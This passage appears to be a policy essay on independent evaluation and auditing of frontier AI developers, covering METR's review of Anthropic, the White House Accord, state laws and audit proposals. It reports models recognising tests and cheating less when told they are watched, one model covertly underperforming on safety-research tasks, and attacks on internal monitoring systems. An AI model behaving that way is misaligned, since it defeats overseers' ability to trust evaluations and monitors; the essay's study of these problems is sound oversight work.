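OpenAI has since introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. For example, a developer might claim that a model cannot reach the internet during training. It would then describe the barriers, report the results of attempts to break through them, and list the assumptions that have to hold, so that a reviewer can challenge each step. OpenAI also requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release.

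The hazards reports that the Atomic Energy Commission required for new reactors worked in much the same way, but most of their reviewers were outsiders, and those reviewers could calculate how much heat a reactor would produce after shutdown. AI developers cannot similarly calculate the danger that a model might work against the people in charge of it. Cotra (2026) notes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring this danger, and that it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught models to do well on the alignment tests.

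OpenAI also monitors what its models do inside the company. The Next Web covered this under the headline *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. A rival that skipped the monitoring could use that computing power for research instead. The monitors may still miss things. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledged that a model's written reasoning does not always accurately reflect its motives.

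Outsiders have tested some company safeguards. In October 2026, an employee of METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers might lose control of AI, and an employee of Redwood Research reported on three weeks of attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring system. They found several new weaknesses, according to METR's *Updates*. A METR employee had done the same at Anthropic in the spring, with similar results. This kind of review tests whether a safeguard works, which a published policy can't show, but it covers only the systems the company opens to reviewers.

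### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR went much further at Anthropic later that year, investigating from 12 August to 29 October how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Faster development matters for safety review because it leaves less time to check each model and could lead to further acceleration.

METR's estimate of how fast Anthropic is improving its models took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees, studied staff surveys, headcount, and the computing power used for training, and saw test results for unreleased models. It did not have unrestricted access to those models or to Anthropic's internal systems, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

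For its main measurement, METR used an index that combines many tests into a single score. It found that Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

Other choices in the analysis gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR said the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to the tests than other companies' models.

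METR estimated that the pace had roughly doubled, but said it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times the old pace. It was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change. It guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. These estimates apply to well-specified tasks with clear answers, so progress on messier work may be slower.

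### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic could delete any non-public information before publication. It deleted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The company said the deletions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

That is a serious reason, because a description of how Anthropic speeds up its research could help rivals do the same. METR also negotiated some protection for readers. It could disclose that Anthropic had made deletions and whether METR's conclusions depended on them, and it published a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss.

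But readers still have to trust METR's judgement on the hardest part, interpreting the hidden evidence. METR said that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were both unsure how to put it together. Cotra, who works at METR, had argued in September that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible, because otherwise outsiders can't tell a rigorous evaluator from an overly friendly one.

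### The August risk report

The access mattered most where METR could compare Anthropic's public statements with its confidential ones. Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 said that AI had sped up the company's research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the confidential version gave a central estimate slightly under two, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the confidential version that one of the company's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

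In fairness to Anthropic, the private report also said the central estimate was more likely to be too high than too low. The difference between 1.97 and 2 matters mainly because 2 is the threshold in the company's safety policy. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that Anthropic reaches the threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is plausibly the cause.

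METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

The week METR published this, Anthropic said in the filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it amended the filing to say that it had met the threshold. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models. The timing suggests that the outside review helped, but companies can also be sued for misleading investors, so Anthropic's lawyers may have had as much influence as METR.

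### How evaluators get in

Evaluators' terms improved quickly in 2026. For a review published on 20 October, METR had only Anthropic's internal risk report to work from, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. Anthropic did not use the veto or delete anything, according to *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers had agreed to those terms before Anthropic announced new ones on 15 October.

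Six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices with access comparable to that of Anthropic's own employees, and the company cannot veto their findings, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic can still require them to leave out certain sensitive information, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

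Anthropic chooses its own evaluators. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), it says it looks for expertise, including an understanding of how tests can go wrong, for instance if a model pretends during training to have the aims its developers want. Evaluators should also be independent, which rules out owning shares in the company or depending on it financially. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. Accenture has had a commercial partnership with Anthropic since 2025, so its independence will need more explaining than METR's.

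METR took no payment for its assessment. It relies on donations and accepts no money from AI companies, nor gifts made or directed by frontier companies' employees. However, it uses large amounts of free computing credit from the companies it studies. Its donors include Britain's AISI, and it has a small contract with the European Union's AI Office. In August 2026 it said it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. That is about seven times the annual budget of the US government's testing centre, though the money may have to last several years.

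Access also makes an evaluator a target for attackers. In March 2026, attackers stole a METR access key for public AI models, and in May others probed METR's systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data. METR (2026) believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it called both incidents near-misses and increased its spending on security. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of secrecy. At the strictest, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. These precautions also prevent colleagues from checking one another's work.

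### Is METR independent enough?

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority it grants. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it shares a research centre with some of them; comparable ties might require an accountant to step aside from an audit.

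METR does lack the authority of a bank supervisor, since Anthropic could end its access and a bank cannot send its supervisors away. The charge that METR is too close to Anthropic is harder to square with its findings, even if their staff know each other socially. In May, after reviewing the company's February risk report, METR (2026) wrote that it did not think the report "adequately supports its conclusion". Among other objections, it considered a staff survey weak evidence because of the sample size and the way the questions were framed. It later publicly disputed the August report too.

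### The White House Accord

METR investigated an open question. An auditor has the narrower job of comparing what a company does with a standard it is supposed to meet.

On 29 September 2026 six companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI.) The Accord contained four commitments but no dates. On 3 December the companies agreed on a timetable with the administration's AI task force, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, sets out:

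| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own team to check that its models are safe |
| 31 December 2026 | Appoint an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Publish a plan, with dates, for technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards of its own for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene independent board members to check whether it is complying |

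These dates make it easier to see whether a company has done anything. But the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, and Faisal (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that missing a deadline carries no penalty.

The deadlines are also in an odd order, since each company has to hire its auditor a month before it needs to have minimum standards. The company sets those standards itself, so an honest auditor could confirm that it met a standard that was too weak, as happened with the Liberty ships' steel. Cotra had warned about this before the companies signed. She thinks that AI companies' safety claims are still too general to verify or disprove, and that outsiders should concentrate on producing evidence before they audit.

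The board committees could matter more than the auditors. Independent directors can question a chief executive and demand a delay, and an auditor's report would give them something to act on. But the companies have agreed only to aim for one meeting.

### State laws

A California law, SB 53, has given some of the companies' promises more force since 1 January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, and its strictest requirements apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to the AI news site TensorFeed. These developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and must report serious incidents to the state, normally within 15 days.

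New York's RAISE Act is similar but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

Neither law makes a developer hire an auditor. San Francisco Public Press' *California pushes AI regulation as experts reveal looming dangers* described an earlier draft of SB 53 that would have, but the final law only requires developers to disclose how they use outside evaluators. California can also fine a large developer up to $1 million if the developer breaks the framework it published. OpenAI could no longer quietly ignore its framework, although it could still publish a revised one. A fine of that size would also mean little to a company that spends billions of dollars on computing.

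California legislators have tried to go further. *SB 813* (2026), a July 2026 analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, examined a bill to create a state commission on AI safety standards. The state Senate had passed the bill by 31 votes to 7 before its latest amendments. A separate bill, which the California Senate Judiciary Committee considered in 2025, would require auditors to enrol with a state agency from January 2027 and let people report auditors' misconduct to that agency. Both were proposals. In October 2026, News From The States' *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) still described mandatory audits as something California wanted, and said its lawmakers were still learning about the job.

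### Are there enough auditors?

Safety review capacity probably cannot be built during an intense technology race, at least for the kind of review that METR carried out. Its assessment of Anthropic took about half a person-year and addressed one question at one company. If all six companies in the Accord wanted a team of six like Anthropic's, they would need 36 people, but METR's website lists 25 technical staff, besides its leaders. METR also investigates incidents, tests new models before release and does its own research.

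Big consulting and accounting firms could supply more people quickly. They know how to check whether a company followed a procedure, kept its records and told its board the truth, and an AI company could fail at any of those. But few of their staff probably know how to tell whether a model behaves differently when it recognises a test. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, said that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. Hugging Face is in early talks to become an evaluator for Anthropic.

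A rush to meet the December deadline could therefore produce auditors in name only. Six companies will look for auditors in the same few weeks, with no agreed qualification for the job, and each will choose its own auditor. An audit firm that hopes to keep a client has a reason to be lenient. METR avoids that problem by refusing the companies' money, but donors might not be willing to pay every year to audit some of the richest companies in the world. The alternatives are a levy that a public body collects and distributes, or a rule that someone other than the company picks the auditor.

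### The case for self-policing

The companies have a reasonable argument for doing much of the checking themselves. Their staff know the models best, can see training as it happens and can stop it within seconds, whereas an outside review takes weeks. Some of the evidence could also help criminals or rivals if shared outside the company. OpenAI (2026) adds that its Preparedness Framework includes practices beyond what the law requires, and no law forced it to pause in August or to shelve a model in September.

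But the companies disagreed about how to respond to the evidence. Days before OpenAI's August announcement, Anthropic had argued in a 186-page risk report that it did not need to pause its most capable models as long as its safeguards held. By late September, Cotra wrote, both companies had reported slowing some of their training to improve safety. Perhaps their models differed enough to justify different decisions in August, but without a common standard, outsiders couldn't tell whether Anthropic had been better prepared or just less cautious.

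Both companies were also moving toward stock market listings, which made delay more expensive. Self-policing works best when a company loses little by stopping or fears an accident more than it fears its rivals, and a race makes both less likely.

Embedded evaluators make it harder for a company to hide a bad decision, but they can't reverse one. In November, METR and Anthropic disagreed about whether the company had crossed a threshold, though they agreed that the danger from its models was low. If METR found that a model was too dangerous to keep training, the arrangement would be under far more strain, because Anthropic could respond by ending METR's access.

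## How far the historical cases apply to AI, and proposals for building capacity

Greater access would not solve every problem for METR and other outside evaluators, because an AI model may recognise a test and behave differently in it. None of the earlier review bodies faced this problem. A film badge at Oak Ridge, for example, darkened by the same amount for a given dose whether or not anyone later read it. An AI evaluation records what a model does in a limited set of situations, and the evaluator has to assume that the model will behave similarly elsewhere.

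Like polio vaccine inspectors, who had to judge whole batches from samples, AI testers see only a sample of a model's behaviour. Suppose a model misbehaves in one real task in 1,000. If it behaves the same way in tests, 3,000 tests have a 95% chance of catching it, the same chance that testing 3,000 doses has of finding live virus present in one dose in 1,000. But if the model recognises nine tests in ten and behaves well in those, it will misbehave in only one test in 10,000, and 3,000 tests will have just a 26% chance of catching it. If it recognises every test and behaves well in all of them, no number of tests will catch it.

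### How well models recognise tests

Models are already fairly good at telling tests from real use. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured this for 12 models in *EvalDetectBench*, using 413 chats and coding sessions from tests and 333 from real use. After each one, they asked the model up to five questions, such as whether the exchange seemed to serve a real need, and counted how often its answers pointed to a test.

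They measured performance by AUROC, on which random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect record scores 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google beat its predecessors. A score of 0.89 means that, given one random test and one random real exchange, the model would rate the test as more test-like about 89% of the time. In 2025, Needham and colleagues used a similar method and found a top score of 0.83, or 0.95 when the models worked as agents. The two collections differ, so the overall rise may not mean much.

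These scores probably overstate how much models notice on their own, because the researchers told the models to look. The real conversations came from public collections that may not resemble a company's traffic. Li and colleagues also had to assume the models answered honestly.

It is less clear whether recognising a test changes what a model does. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were being tested. But when Anthropic examined the internal activity of Claude Mythos 5.2 during automated safety audits, it found signs in 43% of the transcripts that the model was treating the situation as a test and that this affected a real choice. The figures for three earlier models were between 32% and 36%. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic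 should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) complains that Anthropic did not report how the choices changed. A model might behave better because someone is watching, or worse because it concludes that nothing in a simulation is real.

A small experiment suggests that the effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 (Mythos 5.2 with stricter safeguards) a task designed to tempt it into cheating. It cheated 34% of the time, but only 7% of the time when the instructions began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated 57% of the time without it and 53% with it.

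These results came from a couple of days' work on one task, and peralice called them very tentative. Telling a model it is being tested is also different from letting it work that out. Still, anyone who had measured Fable 5.2 only with the warning in place would have missed about four-fifths of the cheating.

According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of a model's alignment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation. This was honest, but it left the developer and the public without the assessment they needed.

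### Sixty-nine days between models

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 is dated 1 September, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) came out 69 days later, on 9 November. A reviewer of AI models who wanted two months of follow-up, as the FDA did for the covid vaccines, would finish at about the time the next model came out. METR's investigation of the pace of Anthropic's research took 78 days, although it studied the company, not a single model.

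Reviewers can build on earlier reviews, since a new version of a model usually resembles the last. But peralice's two versions of Fable came out about ten weeks apart and responded very differently to the same sentence, so reviewers can't assume an old result still holds. They can also test a model while the company is still training it, much as Operation Warp Speed overlapped the stages of vaccine development.

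In September, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of misaligned models causing catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low", because it had become less certain after incidents during hacking tests.

### Private owners, rival states and second chances

In most of the historical cases, the government owned or paid for the dangerous project. The Navy could keep its own submarines in shallow water, and the Atomic Energy Commission could move its own reactor to Idaho. Private companies own the leading AI models and many of the tools for testing them. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) found in *Frontier AI Auditing* that most outside evaluators have only the access that ordinary users get. Vaccine makers were private too, but they needed a licence to sell their vaccines.

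The people who can test advanced models are scarce, and they often have ties to the companies that build them. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some White House officials and AI executives consider existing evaluators too close to the companies. One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation after the investigation ended. Safety officials and companies reply that the field has always been small and that people from the leading companies are well suited to the work.

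None of the earlier bodies could inspect a rival state's work, and an American reviewer today likewise has no power over a Chinese developer. In September 2026 Elon Musk suggested that American and Chinese companies review each other's models, but Curi found that some people thought competition made this unlikely.

The most worrying difference is that people may not be able to correct an AI failure after it happens. Engineers fixed the Liberty ships and the Apollo spacecraft after people had died in them. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, argues that losing control of AI more powerful than people "would be irreversible and likely catastrophic", so developers may be unable to learn by trial and error. The Reactor Safeguard Committee worked on a similar assumption, but it could calculate much of the danger in advance, which AI researchers can't yet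 do.

Developers can still learn from the smaller incidents AI has already caused, including the unauthorised hacking during AISI's tests, if the worst failures would have similar causes. Strong review can also sometimes be introduced before a disaster. Brundage and colleagues point out that American aviation leaders supported a 1926 safety law because they thought aeroplanes could not reach their commercial potential without one. In the drug industry, however, the United States made approval before sale mandatory only after a medicine killed more than 100 people in 1937.

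### What is easier with AI

AI reviewers can repeat an experiment far more easily than their predecessors could. A tester can run one model through the same task 100 times, then change a sentence and repeat the runs, as peralice did. Nobody could launch the same Liberty ship with both square and rounded hatches, so Thompson had to estimate the effect of the design changes from old shipyard records. A failed AI test also wastes mainly computing power, provided that the sandbox contains the model.

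Researchers can also look inside a model. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that the internal activity of all six models it studied differed between test prompts and real ones. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes a study by Hua and colleagues (2025), who trained a model to behave differently in tests. They then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved during a test as it did with real users. If this also works on models that learned to recognise tests without being trained to, it would remove much of the problem. But evaluators would need access to the model's internals, which companies seldom give.

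AI can also do some of the reviewing, as when an AI judge scored the Mythos 5.2 transcripts. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI could summarise documents too sensitive for a company to hand over, and that automated systems could watch for changes to a product between audits. Wedum had too few people at Camp Detrick to do every routine check, but an AI evaluator with enough computing power might be able to.

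AI reviewers may be unreliable at safety review itself. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that GPT-6 Astra had covertly done worse on tasks framed as safety research. It completed about 10% of the graded items, compared with about 16% when the tasks were framed as research to make AI more capable. Someone therefore has to check the AI reviewers' work, which uses up part of the time they save. If the best AI reviewers come from the companies under review, using them also makes the review less independent.

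### A clearinghouse for auditors

Of the proposals for building capacity, *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), from the Federation of American Scientists, deals most directly with who chooses and pays auditors. The Federation, a policy research group, wants the US government to create a clearinghouse that would accredit private auditors and assign them to companies. AI companies could opt in and pay fees, which would also help new audit firms get started. Because the clearinghouse would assign the auditors, participating companies could no longer pick lenient ones, and auditors would not have to please a client to get their next job.

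The Federation prefers private auditors partly because, in its view, recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence and expertise of federal agencies. But the clearinghouse that assigns the auditors would also be a federal body, and a White House that can tell CAISSI to stop publishing could also pressure the clearinghouse's staff. Using several private firms would offer some protection, because officials would have to influence more than one organisation to suppress a finding.

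The opt-in fee is a bigger weakness, because the company with the most to hide has the strongest reason to stay out. Brundage and colleagues think that insurers and government buyers could reward companies that accept audits. But some developers sell little or nothing to the government, and Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that at least one, Safe Superintelligence, is not focused on selling to outsiders.

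In July 2026 the Trump administration was considering a related idea, an independent regulator that would vet AI models with advice from industry, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). The regulator would be patterned on FINRA, the private body that oversees American stockbrokers.

### What an audit would cost

*Frontier AI Auditing*, which the Federation cites, describes four levels of audit. At the lowest, auditors spend a few weeks or months on one system and largely trust what the company tells them. At the second, they repeat some of the company's tests, interview staff and compare its policies with what people actually do. The third gives them continuing access to everything, and the fourth is supposed to catch a company that is deceiving them.

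| Level | Length | Rough cost | When feasible, as judged in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Weeks to a few months | $300,000–600,000 | Already |
| 2. Moderate | Months | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| 3. High | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| 4. Very high | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

Brundage and colleagues call these costs very uncertain, and the last two dates depend on serious investment starting soon. One moderate audit of each of the six companies in the White House Accord would cost at least $6 million, which is a small sum for the companies but more than half of CAISSI's annual budget.

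The NTIA, a US agency that advises on communications policy, has listed two common objections to compulsory evaluations: they would burden smaller businesses, and there are too few standards to evaluate against. The first is easy to meet by auditing only the largest developers. The second is more serious because, without standards, even a well-funded auditor can only give an opinion.

The paper warns that an audit of a company's flagship product can be accurate and still miss a riskier model that only its staff use. The X-ray survey at Navy Yard A had a similar gap because it left out the men who worked aboard ship.

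The paper also argues that private firms should do most of the auditing, because governments struggle to hire experts and keep up with the technology. But AISI has grown to more than 100 technical staff, which suggests that a government can hire experts if it is willing to pay them. Several of the paper's contributors also work for organisations that test AI or certify products, including METR and UL Solutions.

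Brundage and colleagues propose training academics, including graduate students, to increase the supply of auditors. They would bar anyone who owns shares in a company from leading its audit, but would let shareholders join the team if they disclosed their holdings. Banning all shareholders from the team might leave too few experts. The compromise is reasonable, although critics who think METR is too close to Anthropic would probably dislike it.

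### Who checks the auditors?

The quality of an audit depends on the auditor, and a company may not want a good one. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who would audit the AI auditors under the Accord. In Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), another auditor argues that audit firms that do the work properly need protection from cheaper rivals that don't. Both work for companies that sell audits, so they would benefit from rules that kept out cut-price competitors, but they could still be right about what happens without such rules.

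Brundage and colleagues want an AI board like the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created after the accounting scandal at Enron. The AI board would set standards, inspect auditors' work and withdraw accreditation from bad auditors. The accounting board must inspect the largest audit firms every year and publish the results, but according to an article on Columbia Law School's CLS Blue Sky Blog (2026), there is reason to suspect that it is under pressure to go easy on them. An AI board would be vulnerable to the same pressure, especially if only a handful of firms could do the work and it needed all of them.

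A poor assessment system might even be worse than none. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that badly designed assessment could "do more to protect AI companies than people". For instance, a company could point to a clean audit after an accident, much as Drinker's reassuring survey had value for insurers worried about asbestos lawsuits. The Center's companion piece, *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), adds that experts still find it very hard to build tests that reliably measure what they want to know.

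Tiedrich's *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap* (2026), which the OECD published on its AI policy blog as the author's own opinion, aims to improve AI tests. It draws on an international report by more than 100 experts, which found that current tests often fail to predict how models perform in the real world, sometimes because the results are inflated and sometimes because the test conditions are too artificial. Tiedrich argues that better evaluation would help governments make decisions faster and could make trustworthy AI cheaper to run. If so, companies have a commercial reason to help pay for it. But a more realistic test of ordinary performance might not reveal a rare, dangerous failure, which customers might never see.

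### A board that could say no

None of these proposals would let an auditor stop a dangerous project. Hastings-Woodhouse's would give that power to a board, but only if the US government took over the development of artificial general intelligence and put it in a single project. She doesn't take a position on whether the government should do this.

Congress would give a board of technical experts binding authority over the project. The team would have to present a safety case before starting to train a model, using it inside the project, or giving it more access or computing power. Each step would require approval from a supermajority of the board. As with SUBSAFE, the burden of proof would fall on the people who wanted to proceed.

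Junior staff could also halt training. Anyone on a technical team who suspected an imminent danger could do so through a single point of contact, who would not interact with the model in case it tried to manipulate them. The person who raised the alarm might have to justify it within an hour, and longer pauses would need approval from more senior people. Similarly, any worker on Toyota's assembly lines can pull a cord to stop production.

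Hastings-Woodhouse acknowledges that someone could use this power to sabotage the project, but argues that the need for senior approval would limit the damage. A harder problem is that nobody yet knows how to write a full safety case for models much more advanced than today's. She concludes that pauses are likely to be necessary, but a president who believed China was close behind might not accept one.

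Her proposal includes a division that would track other countries' progress and prepare for diplomacy. Better intelligence could prevent another missile gap, but good news about a rival doesn't always slow a project down, as the missile build-up after 1961 showed. The board would therefore need to keep its authority whether the news was good or bad.

### Apollo or the Manhattan Project?

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop artificial general intelligence. A single government project would end the race between American companies, and it might protect models from foreign spies better than the companies could on their own.

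In *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, Chessen and Martell (2025) prefer the Apollo programme to the Manhattan Project as a model. Each cost about 0.4% of US economic output a year, which they put at $100 billion today. They argue that a secret military project would concentrate power and make people distrust AI, as they think the association with weapons made people distrust nuclear power. It could also provoke a militarised race with China, which is very good at building on a huge scale. They want a public, civilian programme that spreads AI's benefits widely and spends heavily on safety research.

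Apollo's safety advantage over the Manhattan Project is less clear than this suggests. The Manhattan Project had a health division before it had most of its dangerous plants, whereas NASA had little independent safety review until the Apollo 1 fire. Apollo was also a race with a deadline, and being a civilian programme didn't protect it from that pressure.

Openness mattered more after something had gone wrong. NASA's review board reported less than three months after the fire, whereas in 1973 officials were still misleading relatives of the patients who had been injected with plutonium.
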